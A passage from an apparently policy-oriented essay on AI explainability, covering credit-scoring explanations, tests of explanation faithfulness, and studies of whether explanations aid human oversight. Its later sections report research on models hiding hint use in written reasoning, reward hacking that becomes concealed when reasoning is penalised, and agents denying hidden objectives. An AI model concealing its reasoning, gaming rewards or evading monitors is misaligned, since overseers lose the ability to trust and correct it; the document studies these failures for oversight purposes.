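To find such changes for a black box, a computer repeatedly alters the application, reruns the model and keeps the smallest alteration that turns a refusal into an approval. Much of the method's appeal is that the lender doesn't have to reveal or even understand how the model works. The EU's highest court has suggested that such an explanation may be enough for people affected by a credit score.

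Sullivan writes that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, whose work made the method well known, gave counterfactuals three purposes: to explain why a decision was reached, to provide grounds for contesting it, and to show the person how to change it. The applicant needs different information for each purpose. To contest the refusal, she needs to know about the missed payments, because the lender may have recorded one of them by mistake. If both records are correct, she can't act on this explanation, since she can't undo a missed payment. She needs to know about income to get a loan next time, and about all three inputs to understand the decision.

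Even the right counterfactual can be no help to her, because it assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose she finds a job that pays $42,500, but has to move house for it. Her years at the address fall to zero, and her score is 1.7 − 1.0 + 0 − 1 = −0.3. The lender refuses her again, even though she did what it told her to. The lender may also retrain its model or raise its pass mark before she returns. A rule meant to help people change the outcome should therefore require the lender to honour its advice for a fixed period, and to warn applicants about changes that tend to come together.

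### Feature attribution

The shares that a feature attribution gives to the inputs depend on what the applicant is being compared with. For a formula that adds up its inputs, each share is the weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the value in the comparison. Here are three comparisons for the same refusal, each of which adds up exactly to her score of −0.5:

| Comparison | Score in the comparison | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
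|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every input | −1.0 | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| An average applicant: $45,000, one missed payment, six years | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Someone on the same income with no missed payments and five years | 0.7 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Her income is the strongest point in her favour in the first row, the main reason for her refusal in the second and irrelevant in the third. All three rows are correct. A lender that says "income was the main factor" tells the applicant almost nothing unless it also says whom it compared her with.

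A black box has no weights that people can simply read off, so researchers have devised methods to estimate the shares. One of the best known, LIME, works roughly like this, as Fleisher (2022) describes it in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, changing details such as the salary or the total debt.
2. Run the black box on each copy and record its decision.
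3. Fit a simple weighted sum to those decisions, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the real application.
4. Report the weights in that sum as the importance of each input.

For the two-unit network described earlier, missed payments would count against the poorer applicant in a weighted sum fitted very close to her case, but in the richer applicant's favour in one fitted close to his.

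The other leading method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a comparison such as the average applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the score. The order of the switches can matter, so the method averages over every order. Suppose the lender subtracts a further 0.4 from people who earn under $35,000 and have also spent less than five years at their address. Our applicant now scores −0.9. The penalty appears only once both inputs have switched. Income is the later of the two in half the orders and years at address in the other half, so SHAP assigns 0.2 of the penalty to each. Compared with the average applicant, income now counts for −0.8, and missed payments and years at address for −0.5 each.

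### Who picks the explanation

A lender with several true explanations can pick the one that suits it. If its records of missed payments are often wrong, it can cite income instead, and few applicants will check the records. If it doesn't want to discuss why it counts years at an address, it can leave that factor out. Sullivan calls this explanation hacking, and cites several researchers who warn that counterfactuals can hide bias.

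A lender can mislead people without meaning to. A program that looks for the smallest change needs a common scale to compare dollars with missed payments. One way is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ. If incomes typically differ by $15,000 and missed payments by one, the $12,500 rise counts as 0.83 and the missed payment as 1, so the program reports income. If incomes differ by $10,000, the rise counts as 1.25, so the program reports the missed payment. The engineer who chose the scale may never have thought about how it would affect what refused applicants are told.

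The rule can fix in advance how the lender selects a counterfactual, including the comparison and the scale, so that the lender can't choose a new method for each applicant. It can also require one counterfactual for every input that could have changed the result by itself. If the lender uses a readable formula, the simplest option is to publish it and let applicants or their advisers do the arithmetic.

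*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) defends attribution methods as a check for discrimination because they can show whether race or gender unduly affected a model's decisions. They can help when race and gender are among the inputs, but the lender's formula includes neither. Suppose recent immigrants have spent an average of two years at their address and other applicants ten. The formula would give the immigrants 0.8 points less on average, the same effect as earning $20,000 less, but an attribution would show no effect of origin. A regulator would find the gap by comparing the two groups' scores, and would then have to ask whether years at an address predict repayment well enough to justify it.

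An explanation can also suggest that a model uses information it doesn't have. According to an article excerpted in the engineering magazine JPT, the news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate the COMPAS court score. The imitation depended on race, and critics took this as evidence that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may have no information about race and may rely on other facts that vary with it. The article objects only to inferring COMPAS's inputs from the imitation, which doesn't settle whether the score treats Black defendants fairly.

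### The objection that such explanations only look like understanding

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that after-the-fact methods often fail to give people what they want from an explanation. They imagine a law school that admits students on their college grades, out of 4, and their score in an entrance test. On invented data for 150 students, a straight-line rule makes nine mistakes and a neural network makes six. The school uses the network, whose boundary between admission and refusal is a curve, but explains refusals with a straight line close to the curve for average students. For a student who scored 175, the line suggests a grade average of about 3.0 would be enough. The network requires at least 3.4, so a student who relied on the line could apply again and fail again.

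The school could instead draw a new line for each student. Babic and Cohen think this exposes a deeper fault, because the rule it gives one student may contradict the result another received. They compare the method to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why the judge refused parole. The clerk notices that everyone the judge released that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. This fits the morning's decisions, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas, so the prisoner might spend a year earning one for nothing.

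The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that decisions need a legitimate justification, which need not be the reason that produced them. A bank could truthfully say that an applicant's income was too low without knowing whether income had affected its model's output. Babic and Cohen respond with the example of two navy pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but says that the gap between them had grown too wide, the follower won't expect him to slow down at the next cloud and may fly into him. The stated reason was acceptable, but it didn't help the follower predict what the leader would do.

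Babic and Cohen accept that judges often can't report their real motives, and that the law can't demand the impossible of them. But anyone can inspect the reasons for a readable model's output, so Babic and Cohen want a strong presumption in favour of readable models. They don't support a general requirement, because some tasks need more accuracy than readable models can offer, though they think a ban on opaque models may be wise in areas such as criminal justice.

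Fleisher had already answered an earlier version of the objection, published in 2021 by Babic, Cohen and two colleagues, who called the result "ersatz understanding". He accepts that the explanation works differently from the black box and sometimes gives a different output, but he denies that this makes it worthless, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same ways. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact, yet students who use it learn something true about pressure and volume. One model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the pattern biologists are looking for. Fleisher argues that LIME does the same when it ignores inputs that make little difference and focuses on small changes, which an applicant is more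 likely to be able to make.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an explanation must copy the model to be useful, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is good. Fleisher concedes that current methods often disagree about which inputs matter most. Physicists know the gas law becomes inaccurate in some conditions, such as high pressure, whereas the law student doesn't know how far she can trust her straight line. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that saved computing by treating deposits from roads as if they spread only five kilometres, but those from farms as if they spread much further. It put too much of the blame on farms, so farmers had good reason to object to this simplification, even though simplifications like the gas law are acceptable elsewhere.

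Babic and Cohen are too quick to call explanations insincere because they differ from person to person. The two-unit network treats missed payments differently for its poorer and richer applicants, so a true account of it has to differ too. The students' real complaint is that nobody told them where each line stops being accurate. A lender could state the range, for instance by promising that its explanation holds for incomes up to $50,000 if nothing else changes, and a regulator could test that promise.

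The strength of the objection depends on what the explanation is for. Fleisher describes an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. An engineer could act on that clue even if LIME's estimate of the snow's importance was slightly wrong, because she could check it with pictures of wolves on grass. The refused applicant has no such check, and may change jobs because of what the lender tells her. She should get exact reasons, or an explanation that someone has tested for cases like hers. Price (2025) draws a similar distinction in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of the article. He thinks people need to understand decisions that involve procedural justice or democratic freedom, but might give up some understanding for better performance in many medical systems.

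The objection gives the lender another reason to use a readable formula. The agent's owner doesn't have that option, so has to treat every after-the-fact explanation of the agent's behaviour as a hypothesis and test it by re-running the task without the suspected cause.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Fitting an explanation to its purpose works only if people can say what they need to find out. Someone looking for hidden aims can't describe in advance the mechanism, the situation that would trigger it or the harm it would do, so anything the explanation leaves out could be what they are looking for. At the 2022 discussion, Doshi-Velez warned that a small part of an opaque model can look flat even though many such parts together make a mountain. Demanding full interpretability is reasonable in principle for this purpose.

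But the purpose of an explanation still limits what it needs to cover. The owner of the payment agent doesn't need to know how the model writes poetry, except where the same machinery could affect how it handles payments. She can list the actions that would do serious harm, such as transferring money, deleting logs or giving the agent wider access, and ask investigators to study what inside the model leads to each. Auditors have already found aims that researchers deliberately planted in models, and did so without fully explaining those models. Searches like these can make a hidden aim less likely but can't rule one out. The rule should therefore set the assurance required for each level of access. An agent that can only propose changes for an engineer to approve needs less assurance than one that can move money by itself.

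## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

Suppose an engineer asks the software agent why it deleted a file, and it replies that the file was a temporary copy and the disk was nearly full. The reply is hard to judge because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and so can produce the reason a person would probably give, whether or not it had anything to do with the deletion. Barez and colleagues add that rewarding helpful answers during training can also encourage models to make up convincing explanations.

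False or misleading explanations of credit decisions can sound as reasonable as accurate ones. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. A lender might tell an applicant that unstable employment counted against her when its model doesn't use employment. It might run the attribution method SHAP twice on the same application and get two different lists of important inputs, because the program samples at random. Or it might truthfully tell her that a higher income, more time in her job and a smaller loan would together have got her approved, without mentioning that being a man would have been enough.

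An inspector can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model in four main ways:

1. Change what the explanation says mattered, and see whether the output changes.
2. Randomise the model, and see whether the explanation changes.
3. Ask for the explanation again in different words.
4. Compare the explanation with evidence from inside the model.

### Changing what the explanation says mattered

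If the lender says employment affected the score, the inspector can enter a different employment record and run the model again. If the score stays the same whatever she enters, the explanation is false for that applicant. She should also change details that the explanation leaves out, such as gender or address, because a true explanation can still omit other factors that affected the score.

This test can reject a true explanation if the inspector changes only one factor at a time. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with high debt and anyone with more than three missed payments, and an applicant has both problems. Either problem is enough for a refusal, so removing just one doesn't get him the loan, and the inspector has to try removing both.

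Re-running the agent once proves little, because its behaviour varies between runs. If it deletes the file in 8 of 10 runs with a full disk and in 7 of 10 with plenty of space, the engineers have no good evidence that the full disk was the reason.

Feature attributions can fail this kind of test even when the software calculates them perfectly. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in 2024 for methods such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison score. Consider again the applicant who earns $30,000, compared with an average applicant who earns $45,000. Here are two models that treat income differently:

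| Income | Effect on the score, model 1 | Effect on the score, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| $32,000 | −0.52 | −0.68 |
| $35,000 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| $45,000 | 0 | 0 |

Income's share is −0.6 in both models, because the share depends only on the first and last rows. A raise of $2,000 would help her under model 1 and hurt her under model 2, and nobody could tell which from the share alone. The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If a type of model is flexible enough to behave this way, as neural networks are, using attributions to predict the effect of a small change will in some cases be no better than guessing.

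The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. It also doesn't apply to the lender's readable formula, in which an extra $1,000 of income always adds 0.04. But it means that a company can't defend an attribution of a neural network by citing the method's mathematical properties. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For this applicant, that means running the model with slightly higher incomes.

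### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model has learned. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers and the explanation hardly changes, it can't have described what the model learned.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps in 2018. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to an image-recognition network. The researchers randomised the network's layers one by one, starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps each time. One popular method, guided backpropagation, produced much the same maps even after the upper layers were randomised. It behaved rather like a program that traces the edges of objects. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" because the viewer already knows the bird ought to matter.

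Some of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested did respond to the randomisation, so the AI Frontiers essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott is too broad in treating the result as a failure of saliency maps in general. But people had been using the failed methods for years, and nobody could have spotted the fault by looking at the maps.

The same fault also appears in research on language models. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2026 that the usual scores for machine-written descriptions of a model's features don't distinguish trained models from random ones. A company that submits a million such descriptions with a high average score should therefore also report the score for a randomised copy of its model. Even a large difference between the two scores would show only that the descriptions depend on training, not that they are correct.

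### Asking again in different words

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, 2025) describes a check in which researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the facts decided the answer, such as a tendency to say yes. Models also made mistakes in their written steps and then silently corrected them, so in those cases the answer can't have come from the steps as written.

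An engineer who asks the agent "Did you delete the file because the disk was full?" may get a yes even if that was not the reason. According to Barez and colleagues, models can contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question, and may tend to confirm whatever explanation the questioner suggests. The engineer should instead ask several fresh copies of the agent an open question, then suggest a false reason to some of them. If those copies accept it, the agent's agreement with a suggested reason is not evidence that the reason is true. Even consistent answers are only weak evidence, because a model can give the same false explanation every time.

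Researchers need a similar check when they explain parts of a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a compelling pattern. When they used a different collection of texts, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

### Looking inside the model

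Some false explanations would pass the other tests. Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That isn't what the researchers saw inside the model. Changing the numbers would not have exposed the difference, because both methods give the right sum.

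Evidence about a model's internals doesn't always help people catch bad behaviour. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In a task about software security flaws, they found signals inside the models that represented the relevant information and influenced the output. Yet a monitor with access to the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common result. In a second task, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

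Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report separately on whether people can see a model's reasoning, whether that reasoning matches the model's internal computation, whether researchers have isolated a mechanism, and whether a monitor can detect the behaviour in question. A rule-maker should ask for evidence on whichever of these the rule depends on, which for the agent's owner is usually detection.

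### How often written reasoning leaves out what mattered

People are especially likely to trust an agent's written reasoning because it looks like a record of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that plausible legal reasoning, for example, can hide a bias a model learned from its training data. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark about which answer the user preferred or information that seemed to come from the grading program. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

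*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an overseer shouldn't take length and detail as signs of honesty. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. He also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models suppress what they have recognised, though the answers may omit the hint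 because they are short. An inspector who sees only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

A rule that set a minimum rate would have to specify how to measure it. Young reports that three automated methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a company near the threshold could pass by choosing a lenient method.

The hint test can also fail reasoning that omits the hint but contains steps that helped produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaces the reasoning with dots, the other trains the model to forget the content of individual steps, and both check whether the answer changes. Reasoning that never mentions the hint can pass either test.

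*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides a useful way to separate these questions. It sets three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- **Sufficiency:** the written reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** it contains everything in the question that affected the answer.
- **Necessity:** the model uses the reasoning, instead of going straight from the question to the answer.

The hint experiment tests whether the reasoning is complete, and replacing the reasoning with dots tests whether the model needs it. An engineer can still learn something from reasoning that is necessary but incomplete. If the agent's reasoning shows that it searched for old files to free up space, she knows part of what led to the deletion, even if an instruction in a file it had read also played a role. If the agent didn't need the reasoning, it might have deleted the files without it, and the reasoning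 may be only a justification.

Even *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts that incomplete reasoning can be informative, though a supporter of full interpretability would insist on completeness. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, goes further. METR's researchers prefer to think of written reasoning as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, not as a story about its thoughts. Their experiments suggested that it might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

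### Reasoning the model cannot do without

A hint that states the answer requires no work, so a model can follow it without writing anything about it. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot also tried hints that a model had to work out. One told the model to number the letters from A = 0 and find the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted answer is C.

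Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, using 60 questions that each model could usually answer correctly without help. When given a simple hint towards a wrong answer, every model chose that answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose the same answer with no hint, by 3 to 38 percentage points. For hints that needed calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that used such a hint generally wrote out the calculation. An earlier study found the same pattern in Google's Gemini models.

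This is encouraging for the agent's owner, because diverting money through a payment system unnoticed would probably take a lot of planning. Dhoot cautions, however, that the models may have ignored the harder hints because they could not work them out or were less inclined to follow them, rather than because they could not hide using them. A developer would also have to repeat the measurement for every new model, because models differ in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

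The models mostly wrote out their use of a hint even when they didn't need to. In a further experiment with five types of hint, no model concealed its use of the hint more than 30% of the time on any task. Dhoot thinks this behaviour may come from training, and warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought can fail even when the model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). Developers may also build models that need to write less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a September 2026 TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. The more a model can work out internally, the fewer tasks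 will require it to write out its reasoning.

### How demanding good explanations can spoil them

Written reasoning is useful to overseers partly because developers have not trained models to write reasoning that overseers like. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't fix the bug.

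*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over this small run, which was not part of any product, the use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

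If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's earlier experiments with strong pressure on written reasoning had supported the same conclusion.

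A regulator could cause the same damage by fining companies whenever an agent's reasoning showed signs of cheating, because companies would then have a motive to train the agent to write innocent-looking reasoning. A better rule would forbid companies from rewarding or penalising the reasoning during training, and would let them report what they find in it without being punished.

Training can still make a model's reasoning misleading when nobody grades that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which models learned to cheat for reward. The researchers added a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before this training. A model trained this way still learned to cheat, but its reasoning read as though it were solving the problem.

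*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why this might happen. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, and a monitor catches 20% of safety violations and deducts 20 points for each one it catches. Breaking a rule to finish the task earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points on average. If the agent often fails when it obeys the rule, and earns only 4 points on average, training will favour breaking it. Training will also favour any reasoning that leads to the violation, such as an argument that the rule doesn't apply in this case, although nobody has rewarded the argument itself.

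Developers can try to train models to reason more faithfully, but they have to choose a measure of faithfulness to train on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvements on one measure may not carry over to others. An inspector should therefore use a test that the developer has not used in training.

### What models can learn to report about themselves

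Some evidence about introspective reports is more encouraging. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices, such as which of two flats to take, using random weights for attributes like natural light and quiet surroundings. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute had counted, their answers matched the learned weights fairly closely. The models could not have succeeded by repeating what people usually want from a flat, because the weights were random.

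Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of accurate reports. The models' reports became more accurate, even about decisions that this training had not covered. A company could do something similar with an agent that chooses between suppliers, and then check the weights it reports by changing the price or delivery time in an offer.

Barez and colleagues cite later studies in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives reported them with high accuracy, and other models learned to describe how further training had changed them. Barez and colleagues conclude that some failures of introspection may come from current training methods rather than a basic limit on what models can report. They also warn that training models to report on themselves can reduce their general ability, and that a model may give a wrong account of itself with great confidence.

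When an agent discloses a hidden aim, engineers can check it. If the agent says that it favours one supplier whatever the price, they can offer it the same goods under different supplier names. A denial gives them no specific aim to test for, and an agent will deny having a hidden aim whether it has none, has one that it can't detect, or is concealing one.

Suppose one agent in 100 has a hidden aim and, after training, agents disclose 90% of the aims that researchers plant. If they disclosed naturally arising aims just as often, and never reported one they didn't have, a denial would reduce the chance of a hidden aim from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. But an agent whose aim depends on secrecy has a reason to deny it. If every agent with a hidden aim denied it, the chance after a denial would still be about 1 in 100. Researchers can measure the disclosure rate only for aims they already know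 about, so they can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using self-reports to decide quickly what to investigate and to suggest explanations that other methods can test, but not to establish that a model has no deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives. The agent's owner should follow up on anything the agent discloses, but should not treat its claim to have nothing to disclose as a reason to give it more access.

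## Checking that partial explanations improve oversight

An explanation of a model can be accurate without helping the person who reads it. A loan officer might read an accurate account of why a model recommends refusing a loan, find it sensible, and miss that the recommendation is wrong. A rule that requires explanations assumes that people oversee a model better with them than without them, and researchers can test this.

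They have done so for two groups. People who use a model's advice, such as loan officers, have to notice when it is wrong in a particular case. Auditors and developers' safety staff study a frontier model as a whole, looking for dangerous behaviour such as a hidden aim.

### Pricing flats with a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood, most of them with help from a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. The predictions were identical for nearly all the flats, so only the presentation differed.

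People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included flats that the model priced badly. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment gave the same result with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

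In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the readable model again did worse if they saw no warning. Both groups corrected the price more when they saw it, and they did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked how unusual the flat was.

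The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and trained loan officers might do better. But the researchers note that they could design the misleading flats only because they had read the weights and seen that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Doctors found the asthma fault in the pneumonia model similarly, by studying its curves. Readability can therefore help someone who examines a model before it goes into use, even if it does not help the lay people or experts who later use its advice.

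### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping, whether or not they saw explanations. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their decisions.

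Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence in that answer. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

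On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews, explanations written by a person did no better than those generated by software.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the overall figures don't show. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

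If the lender's model is usually right, explanations can improve loan decisions while weakening oversight. Suppose the model gives good advice in 800 of 1,000 cases, and explanations lead officers to accept five more of every hundred good recommendations and five more of every hundred bad ones. They accept 40 more good recommendations and 10 more bad ones. The lender makes 30 fewer mistakes overall, but its officers catch 10 fewer of the model's errors. An inspector who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that explanations had improved oversight.

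The same problem affects appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people follow correct advice or overrule wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 63.9% with explanations, and to 66.9% when people also saw what the AI concluded from each kind of data separately. But the AI was right in three-quarters of the cases, so people could have raised their score just by following it more often.

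### What the pooled studies found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

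Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together only 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. A lender that wants officers to catch the model's errors may therefore gain more from training them to assess loans than from showing them explanations.

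Newer research is more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and warn that it doesn't show that explanations caused the larger improvement, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The result also doesn't show that people caught more errors, because they may just have agreed more often with an AI that was better than they were.

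### Experiments with loan applications

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a situation close to the lender's. Each of its 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactuals. The others got explanations through a chat, which in one version was run by a language model.

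When participants had first decided correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, those who saw no explanations kept to their own decision 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those who used the dashboard and 11% for those who talked to the language model. People who talked to the language model also spent nearly three times as long on the study as those without explanations, and were worse than the other chat and dashboard users at identifying which inputs mattered to the AI. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, with no significant difference between them.

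He et al. think the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Their result also casts doubt on a simple remedy that Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. had suggested, which is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the model's. He et al. did this in every case, and people with explanations still gave up correct decisions.

In a loan experiment with more encouraging results, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) gave 288 people eight loan requests and compared several kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations made people more accurate, even though participants found them harder to understand. At least part of the gain came from people relying on the AI more when it was right. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy.

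Explanations can help people accept correct answers. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* looked at questions about medical scan reports that people without AI help tended to get wrong. When the AI gave the right answer, 88.9% of people's final answers were correct if it also gave an explanation, compared with 76.4% if it didn't. Being persuaded of a right answer helps a patient understand a report, but oversight also requires people to resist persuasive explanations of wrong answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. Across three studies, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the effect of language-model explanations on how well people recovered from the AI's errors varied with the task.

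Changing how people work with the AI may be more effective than explaining its answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people on the 46 questions it had got right but did not meaningfully help them on the other 76. When people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, this imbalance did not appear. A lender could similarly ask a loan officer to check an applicant's income and missed payments against the original documents before showing the officer the model's recommendation.

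### A trial the lender can run

The lender can test whether explanations help its officers by using past loans with known outcomes. It gives each of its 40 officers 50 of these applications, including 10 on which the model's advice was wrong. Only half the officers see explanations. The lender then compares how many of the model's errors each group catches and how much good advice it rejects, because an officer who overruled everything would catch every error.

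Each group faces 200 wrong recommendations in total. If explanations had as large an effect as the dashboard in He and colleagues' experiment, one group would catch about 114 errors and the other about 58, a difference the lender would easily notice. A gap of less than about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The lender should also include some unusual applications, since ordinary ones may not reveal the weakness that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found.

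If the explanations fail this trial, the lender should stop showing them to officers by default, but still give them to refused applicants and to the staff who check the model for faults.

### Four teams search for a hidden objective

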